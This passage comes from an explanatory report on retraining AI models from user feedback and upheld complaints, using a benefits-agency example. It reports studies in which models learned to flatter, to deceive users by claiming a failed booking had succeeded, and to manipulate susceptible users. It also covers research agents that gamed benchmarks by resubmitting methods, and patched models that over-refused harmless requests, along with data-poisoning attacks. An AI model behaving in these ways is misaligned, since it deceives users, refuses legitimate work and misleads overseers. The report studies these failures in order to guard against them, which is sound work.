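| Correct refusals of people with irregular income | 50 | Refuse |
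| Ordinary claims with steady income | 100 | The same decision as before |

The last row is there to stop the model from getting worse at claims nobody complained about.

A second reviewer should check the labels, because even a few wrong ones may do a lot of damage. In another of Kongsilp's experiments, a small model shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. In a different set of five runs, the judge was a second model that read only the simulated user's reaction. Three of those runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night, because the judge had misclassified as approval one to three exchanges in which the user gave up, thanked the model for trying and left. Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended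 to be lower when the accepted attempts included more failures, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

Accurate lessons weren't enough. With a stricter judge, four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks, but the judge accepted few attempts, and by day 60 those runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. The models were very small, Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and training continued every night regardless of the results. A vendor that retrains a much larger model once, on material it has checked, should be safer. Still, the results favour the agency's slow procedure over learning directly from whatever claimants write, and they suggest keeping old cases in the training set when new ones arrive.

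### What models have learned from real conversations

None of the studies in this section trained a model on complaints that an independent reviewer had upheld. The closest evidence from real users comes from their ordinary messages to chatbots, such as complaints that the code doesn't run or requests for a shorter answer.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find feedback automatically. When it had to label every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Praise was also a poor guide, because many users in LMSYS praised a model for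 going along with attempts to get round its safety rules.

For the training experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to users' requests. In one version it saw only the request, and in another it also saw the original answer and the user's criticism of it. The researchers trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. The results for WildChat were:

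| Training material | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests where the user criticised the first answer | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

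Including the criticism helped both models on MT-Bench, the easier benchmark, and hurt both on WildBench, the harder one. With the LMSYS conversations, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely.

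Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results without writing new answers. Their method treats the user's next message as hindsight. A model has answered a request *x* with an answer *y*, and the user has replied with a message *o*. The method goes through the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compares two probabilities:

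*A*ᵢ = log( π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) )

The denominator is the probability of token *y*ᵢ given the request and the answer so far. The numerator is its probability given the user's reply as well. If the reply makes the token less likely, *A*ᵢ is negative and training makes the model less likely to write it. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, so the extra words after "yes" receive negative values. If the user's next message is an unrelated arithmetic question instead, the values are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

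The agency's reviewer, rather than the user, could provide the hindsight. Suppose the model gave the word "refused" a probability of 80% in the freelancer's decision, but gives it only 10% after reading the reviewer's reason, that the rules average income over twelve months. Then *A*ᵢ is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training would discourage the refusal without anyone writing a corrected decision. This works only if the model understands the reason, which the vendor can check beforehand by adding the reason to the file and seeing whether the decision changes.

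Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, they also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
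| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mostly maths and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent, and selecting the conversations helped. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Training that model to imitate the answers in the logs instead halved its AlpacaEval score, to 18.9. Many of those answers came from older, weaker models, and users had often complained about them.

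### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from what each study compared. Kleine Buening and colleagues mainly compared a trained model with the same model before training. Liu and colleagues' method also worked by that standard, since training on answers written with the criticism in view improved six of their eight scores. It did badly only against a harder comparison, new answers that the same strong model wrote without seeing the criticism. Their negative result therefore shows only that a better model's fresh answer is often more useful than a revision based on an unclear complaint, not that feedback is useless.

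A rewritten answer may also differ from the original in length, order and tone, and the model learns these differences along with the correction. The hindsight method, by contrast, mostly affects the words to which the user's message is relevant. Whether it helps seems to depend on the model and the data. When Li and colleagues ran a version of it on simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B's score rose slightly, from 49.2 to 49.6, while Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7.

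They attribute such mixed results to the fact that one message often asks for several things, not all of which should become a general rule. They split each message into required fixes, optional refinements and content with nothing reliable to learn. If a user asks for a factual correction, a kitchen analogy and a poem on another subject, only the correction should change how the model answers everyone. In real conversations, required fixes made up 19% of the parts that Qwen3-8B extracted. Training on the fixes and handling the refinements separately raised the two models' scores to 55.9 and 53.2 on the simulated data, but the gains were smaller with real feedback. The first feedback on a task was clear, specific and relevant enough to use fully in 50% of the real cases, compared with 97% of the simulated ones, so results with simulated users probably overstate how easy this kind of learning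 is.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) rejects the view that feedback is too noisy to use. The researchers asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They blame earlier disappointing results on automated judges, which often preferred the revision that had missed the problem. However, they tested revisions and did not train a model on them. The success rates for real conversations also come from an automated judge, which agreed only weakly with human checkers on those conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

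They also used a model to classify whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified 48% that way. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe can reasonably add that it should be vegan, but the recipes given to other users don't need to change. This may help explain why *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from users' written feedback when it measures results for individual users. A change that suits the person who asked for it can count as an improvement by that measure but look like noise on a general benchmark.

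Review could remove much of this noise. A reviewer who upholds the freelancer's complaint has decided that it was justified and rests on a rule that applies to every claimant, and has worked out what the right output would have been. This should produce better training data, but none of these studies tested it. Because their benchmarks measure general quality, even a clear gain wouldn't show that a particular error had stopped.

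### What developers say they train on

Developers' public accounts mostly describe ratings and other signals that nobody has reviewed. OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in the update it withdrew in April 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in production, lists the signals its developers tried, including whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, reacts with a heart or a thumb, or comments on the answer. With each update, the developers rebuild one of their training sets from recent conversations, guided by models that predict what people prefer.

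The written comment is the closest of these signals to a complaint, because it can include a reason. But it is listed as a sign that the response needs improvement, with no mention of anyone who decides whether the user is right. When people have made formal demands over false statements about themselves, the OpenAI measures that Canadian regulators describe are mostly blocks and web searches.

Good public evidence shows that developers train on ratings, but none of these accounts describes a developer training on adjudicated complaints. Some may do so privately. A support team that confirms a fault could easily pass the case to the people who train the model, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. A developer could show whether it does this by publishing how many complaints it upheld before each new version, and how many of those it used for training or kept as test cases. The benefits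 agency could ask for the same figures in its contract with the vendor.

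## When user feedback makes a model less safe

User ratings are easy to collect and need no review, but training on them can do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgment.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

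OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

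The automated tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company didn't require models to pass a test for sycophancy before launch. OpenAI gave more weight to the results of the automated and A/B tests than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

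The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because such tests partly measure success by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model rewarded for getting thumbs-up clicks will probably get more of them, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

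The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its account doesn't include reward weights or test scores, so outsiders can't work out how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the fault.

### Why ratings and complaints disagreed

OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, and it thanked the people who spoke up. So users' complaints helped expose a fault that their ratings had helped cause, which was possible because complaints and ratings provide different information.

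A thumbs-up means that a user liked one answer when she read it. If she asks about her business plan and is told it is brilliant, she may sincerely like the answer, but she can't see that everyone else's plan gets the same praise. She might complain a day later, after comparing answers with a friend or reading that the model's answers encouraged a stranger to act on his anger. By then she is judging a pattern and can say what is wrong with it.

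Adding up ratings also hides serious harm. If 60 people enjoy a little flattery and one person makes a ruinous decision because of it, the training data may contain 60 thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, or no thumbs-down if that person hasn't yet realised the advice was bad.

### How a small reward tips the balance

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The flattering answer wins once *w* is above 0.5. (If the developer makes the two weights add up to 1, this is the same as giving approval more than a third of the total.)

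Training rarely makes a model give the winning answer every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the probability of each answer. In the paper's idealised version of the training, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward. A larger β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards, the opposite of its effect in DPO. The last column below is calculated for a model that flattered 30% of the time before training, with β set to 10.

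| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 76% |

When the approval signal has a weight of 0.25, flattery falls from 30% to 14%. A developer who compares the model only with its earlier version will see an improvement, even though flattery would have fallen to 5% without the signal.

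The same arithmetic shows how several changes can do damage together even if each looks harmless alone. If three new signals each had a weight of 0.2 and favoured the flattering answer by 0.4, each would add 0.08 to that answer's score. One alone wouldn't close the gap of 0.2 on the main reward, but the three together would add 0.24. OpenAI's changes weren't all reward signals, but they may have combined in a similar way.

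Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases flattery exactly when the average of *e*^(β*r*) is higher among the model's flattering answers than among its honest ones. When β is small, training is gentle and this amounts to comparing average rewards. When β is large, training is strong and a few very high scores can decide the result. Suppose every honest answer scores 0.7, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0.4 and the tenth scores 1.2. Flattery has the lower average, 0.48, and training with β at 1 makes it rarer, but training with β at 5 makes it more common. A mild trial run could therefore mislead a developer about what the full training will do.

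The bias starts when people favour answers that agree with them, because the reward model learns from their preferences to score agreement highly. In the researchers' experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Before the ChatGPT case, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested how unsafe user feedback could make a model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

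| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-like chat about a temptation, such as drugs or violence | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Doubts about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the bad consequences |
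| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

In a further test of the therapy chats, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often found no change. A general test could easily miss this behaviour because the model still behaves well with the other 98% of users.

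Two countermeasures only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked better in some situations, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

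The researchers designed the users' reactions and concede that the setup for harmful advice was unrealistic. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so with real people.

### What real users' reactions did

For a later live experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a heart to an answer from the company's chatbot. They combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

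| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained on hearts therefore learned to say goodbye, and when hearts were given the highest weight, it sometimes said it turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

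Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. The gain was also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase adds about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

These results are much milder than the 2024 ones. But the researchers mainly looked at the tone, length and type of conversations, so they would probably have missed manipulation aimed at a few susceptible people. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such people may well be more common.

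Feedback doesn't always make a model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' written replies instead of clicks and found small gains and few losses. But they warn that their method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

### When a model that learns on the job decays

Kongsilp's experiments with nightly training also show how damage can build up over a longer time. In the simulated store, a run whose judge had access to the true outcome kept its gains for a year. When the model judged its own work after receiving the user's comments, the scores of five runs rose from about 15 out of 100 to an average of 52 in the first week. They fell back to 15 by day 14 and averaged 5 after a year. None of the four designs for the part of the model that the training altered stopped the decline.

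The first night mattered most for runs in which a separate model read the users' reactions. Of 20 such runs, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended their first two weeks with 3 points or fewer. Of the other 13 runs, 12 ended with at least 28 points, and the remaining one had never accepted a lesson.

To exclude polite give-ups from the lessons, Kongsilp built a reader that first checks whether a reaction is a judgement of the result at all. On the same recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints misread as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of real acceptances recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%.

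Interpreting user feedback more accurately couldn't help in the customer-service task, because customers thanked the model for failures they couldn't see. The larger of two models completed 23% of its test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. Kongsilp concludes that learning from users worked reliably only where the judge filtered out failures and the users could see the outcome.

The study measured competence, not safety, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete purchases. Flattery is harder to detect than a missing purchase, so a judge of flattery might accept even more bad lessons.

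### Attackers, frequent users and people outside the conversation

Feedback can also mislead because of who gives it. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker who could add items directly to a preference dataset could make a model speak well or badly of a chosen target by poisoning 1–5% of the data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that even one ordinary user's votes could change what a model told everyone, including about matters of fact.

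Frequent users can distort training without meaning to. In a hypothetical example, 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 users rate 40 answers each and the other 950 rate one each, so 5% of the users supply 68% of the ratings. If those 50 approve of flattering answers 80% of the time and everyone else approves 30% of the time, the approval rate is 64% when the developer weights every rating equally, but about 33% when it weights every user equally.

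Even correct lessons can make a model worse at other tasks if most of them concern one kind of task. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, about three quarters of the lessons based on true outcomes came from airline bookings. The larger model's score on airline bookings rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These results are only suggestive because they come from three runs and short tests.

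Some users want things that would harm other people. A landlord who asks how to keep families with children out of his flats may give a refusal a thumbs-down, but those families can't rate the response. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people rarely reward a model for saying no. In the benefits example, the decision affects the freelancer, but only the agency's caseworkers use the model. If the vendor trains it on their clicks, and they like decisions that close a file quickly, the model may learn to refuse the freelancer faster.

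A developer who notices a fault may over-correct it. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations where users state a belief, 900 users are right and 100 are wrong. The model agrees with 95% of those who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, so it makes 45 + 60 = 105 mistakes. The developer then penalises all agreement, and the rates fall to 80% and 20%. Sycophancy has dropped by two thirds, but the model now makes 180 + 20 = 200 mistakes, mostly by contradicting users who are right.

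### Matching safeguards to failures

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Review before training | Thanks for failures, malicious votes, requests that harm others | Mistakes the reviewer shares |
| Penalty for agreeing with false beliefs | Sycophancy | False beliefs that nobody has identified |
| Noise-corrected reward model | Mistaken ratings | Errors on subjects that the checked labels don't cover |
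| Agreement across opposed groups | Campaigns and one-sided crowds | Flattery that every group enjoys |
| Limits that feedback can't loosen | Popular demands for harmful answers | Harm that the check doesn't recognise |

The best evidence for review before training is the gap between the runs where Kongsilp used a judge who knew the true outcome and Kongsilp's other runs. Automated review has done less well. Williams and colleagues used a second model, but it let subtler manipulation through, and when Han and colleagues tried to filter out feedback that penalised proper refusals, the bias shrank only marginally. People can't review millions of clicks, but a developer could have them read a few hundred of the answers the reward model scores highest, since training will make similar answers more common.

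To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with an approval weight of 1, that penalty is 0.2, which would keep flattery at its original 30% instead of letting it rise to 76%. Because the penalty applies only to false beliefs, it avoids the over-correction described above. But someone has to know which beliefs are false, and the penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had.

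Noise correction estimates how often ratings are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use two error rates that can differ from answer to answer: μ (mu), the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν (nu), the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. A small set of checked labels, in their main experiments 5% of the training data, lets them estimate both. For any kind of answer, it follows that:

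share that is really good = (share rated good − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If users rate 55% of flattering answers as good, but mistakenly rate 10% of good answers as bad (μ) and 40% of bad answers as good (ν), then only (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.40) = 0.15/0.5, or 30%, of the flattering answers are really good. If the two error rates add up to 100%, users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers as good, so the ratings can't distinguish between them and the formula divides by zero.

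Pan and colleagues then used the corrected reward model to train a language model, Qwen3-8B. It scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, compared with 0.665 after training on an uncorrected reward and 0.749 with the best rival method tested. But the researchers created the wrong ratings by flipping correct labels. They didn't test the method on real users' mistakes or on a campaign, which might focus on a subject with no checked labels. An agency using this method should take its checked labels from a random audit, not only from upheld appeals.

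Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users add context to other people's posts. X generally shows a note only if users who have tended to disagree in the past both rate it helpful. A developer could treat approval of a model's answers the same way. Suppose 500 raters belong to one political camp and 100 to another. A partisan answer pleases 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second, while a balanced one pleases 65% and 60%. The partisan answer has higher average approval, at 77% to 64%. If the developer instead scores each answer by its approval in the less satisfied camp, the balanced one wins by 60% to 10%, and a large campaign from one camp achieves little. But this rule was designed for notes on posts, and its success there wouldn't show that it works in training. It also offers little protection against ordinary flattery, which people in both camps may enjoy.

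Han and colleagues gave safety its own reward, but safety scores still fell, because in a weighted sum enough hearts can make up for a less safe answer. They suggest adding a limit, so that hearts count only when an answer also scores highly on helpfulness, but they didn't test this. If approval in the earlier example counted only when the main reward was at least 0.7, the flattering answer would score 0.6 in total, and the honest one would score higher whatever the weight on approval.

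The same principle can protect a rule in the behaviour specification. If 10,000 people give a thumbs-down to refusals to help track a former partner's phone, the developer shouldn't train on those ratings. The rule may still be wrong in some cases, such as when it stops the model from helping someone find out whether her own phone is being tracked. She should be able to contest the rule by giving her reasons to someone who has the authority to change it and who can also consider the people who would be tracked if the rule were looser.

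## Checking that the correction worked

The vendor has retrained its model on the corrected claims, and in the following month people with irregular income file 11 appeals instead of 80. That looks like success, but a fall in appeals isn't proof, so the agency and the vendor have to check the correction itself:

1. They rerun the contested claims on the new version, several times each.
2. They run the 40 claims kept out of training, half of which the model should pay and half refuse, along with new variants of them.
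3. They rerun claims nobody complained about, plus general tests of ability and safety, to look for damage elsewhere.
4. For two weeks, the new version decides a tenth of the claims with irregular income while caseworkers decide the same claims independently. The agency compares the results before moving the rest.
5. An auditor reviews a random sample of the new decisions.
6. The agency tells everyone whose complaint it upheld what has changed, and how to report the same error again.
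7. The agency reopens the fault if it returns, using a limit it set before the release.

A staged release catches a fault only if someone looks for it, and OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update mostly measured whether users liked it. The letters help the agency as well as the complainants, because someone who has won an appeal will recognise the error if it happens again.

### Fixes that are too narrow or too broad

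The vendor trained the model on 50 of the contested claims, so correct decisions on those show little more than that the training had some effect. The 20 upheld claims kept out of training are better evidence, but the sample is small. A model that still refused 14% of such claims would pay all 20 about 5% of the time. So even if the model pays all 20, it could still be refusing almost 100 of the 700 claims it wrongly refused before.

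A fix can also work for one wording and fail for another. *Model editing* changes a small part of a model's numbers to replace a single fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English. When asked to complete a sentence about what her mother tongue is *not*, the edited models still answered "English". All nine editing methods tested failed on negated sentences, although they had done well on standard tests. The researchers suspect that an edit links the name to the new word regardless of the rest of the sentence.

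*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found that older editing methods generalised unexpectedly well on recent models in ordinary chat, and it attributes much of the apparent failure to how researchers test edits. This is a good reason for the vendor to test its fix on files like those the agency sends.

Paraphrases can also expose faults in unedited models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested several models on harmful requests in 44 languages. Paraphrased requests succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B 6.1% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the main wording. The difference was small, but paraphrases succeeded more often against every model tested.

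Other fixes are too broad. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that adjust a model's internal activity to make it refuse harmful requests it had answered. For each request, they generated 19 variants with the same harmful aim and 10 harmless requests with a similar structure or vocabulary. One method raised a Llama model's refusal rate on the harmful requests from 31.2% to 81.5%. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 0.07 points, but its refusal rate on the harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 29.2%.

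In the benefits example, the equivalent of a harmless request is a claim that resembles the freelancer's but that the agency should refuse, such as one where the average income is above the limit. If the vendor tested the model only on the claims it had wrongly refused and on a general benchmark, it wouldn't notice that the model now approved these claims too.

### Damage elsewhere

Comparing old and new decisions is a cheap way to look for side effects. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, measures drift as the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions:

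*D* = Pr[ *g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*) ]

Here *g* is the outcome that a version chooses for case *x*. If the vendor reruns last month's 10,000 refusals, a good fix should change about 690 of the 1,200 with irregular income and few of the other 8,800. If it changes 200 of the others, a reviewer should read those 200 cases. Some of the changes may be improvements, since 100 of the 8,800 refusals were wrong. The measure misses changes that don't affect the outcome, such as a correct refusal that now quotes the wrong income, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

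The damage may appear in answers that have nothing to do with benefits. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models began to behave toxically when asked about other things. This is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a 27.7% rate of emergent misalignment in its own setup. According to *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), the effect can occur even when the fine-tuning data are a small fraction of the text the model has learned from.

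Correct benefit decisions are probably much safer training material. The original effect didn't appear with secure code, or with flawed code presented as teaching material. But researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured effect changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Its benchmark covers eight kinds of misbehaviour and compares each fine-tuned model with one trained on matched harmless data. The vendor could similarly retrain a second copy of its model on ordinary claims only. If both copies get worse at something, the freelancers' claims are probably not the cause.

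Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used several checks together in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability and tested leading methods in simulated conversations. Methods developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise.

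They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping chance would raise its score. A vendor that wants to close a complaint has a similar temptation, so the agency should hold the 40 test claims and show the vendor only the scores. It should also replace the claims from time to time, because if the vendor tries dozens of fixes against the same 40, the best score will be partly luck.

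### When a model grades the fix

A simple program can check whether the benefits model paid or refused each claim correctly. An assistant's answers are free text, so developers often use another model to judge them, and that model may fail to detect that a fault is gone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this in their September 2026 study of user feedback. They took 500 hard questions, on subjects such as programming, maths and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model made four faulty copies of each answer. It reversed cause and effect in one, left out a crucial detail in another, swapped a name or number in a third and inverted a condition in the last. Human checkers confirmed that the change had spoiled the answer in 92% of a sample of 64.

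A large model and a small one then revised all 2,000 faulty answers twice, once with a simulated user comment explaining how to fix the fault and once without. The comments raised the share of faults fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model. For the small model, the share rose from 49.2% to 80.8% in the paper's tables, although its text gives 42.7% and 77.9%. Even a comment that only said the answer was wrong raised the share by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. The researchers also had both models revise 1,000 answers that real users had criticised.

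Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the comment. The table covers only the pairs in which the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not, so Gemini should always have preferred the fixed answer.

| Faulty answers | Reviser | Pairs | Judge preferred the fixed answer | Judge preferred the unfixed answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
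| Planted faults | Large model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted faults | Small model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real users' complaints | Large model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real users' complaints | Small model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could recognise the faults when nothing else had changed, choosing the original answer over its faulty copy at least 96% of the time. But revisions change many things at once, and those made without feedback more often improved style and layout, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

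Judges also did worse on faults they couldn't have fixed alone. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the fault without feedback, but 72.2% if it had needed feedback. The results for real users are less certain because they rely on a weak automated check.

A developer that only asks a judge which version gives better answers may therefore reject a working fix, or release a version whose answers read well but still have the fault. The developer should give the judge the reviewer's reason and ask whether that fault is gone. On the planted faults, a judge that knew the right correction agreed well with human checkers (kappa 0.81). People should still check a sample of the judge's verdicts, especially for complaints from real users.

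### Why silence proves little

Suppose the fix leaves 10 wrong refusals among about 510 refusals of people with irregular income each month. If 10% of wrongly refused people appeal, as before, the agency will receive about one justified appeal a month, and none in about a third of months. Even with 30 wrong refusals a month, about one month in 24 would pass without a justified appeal. A month without one is therefore good evidence only that there are fewer than about 30 wrong refusals a month. If the appeal rate has fallen to 2%, it is good evidence only that there are fewer than about 150.

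*Missing data as data* similarly argues that 99% of a city's people reporting no burglaries is much better evidence than 10% reporting none.

If an auditor instead reviews 150 randomly chosen refusals and finds no error, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%. This comes from the *rule of three*: if none of *n* randomly chosen cases has an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The reasoning is short:

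- If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
- Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, and the limit for 150 refusals rises to about 3%.

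| Refusals audited without finding an error | Upper limit on the error rate (95%) | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 150 | 2% | 50 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |

If 10 of the 510 refusals are wrong, an audit of 150 refusals will find about three of the errors on average and has only about a 3% chance of missing all 10. The audit will probably reveal more errors than a month of appeals.

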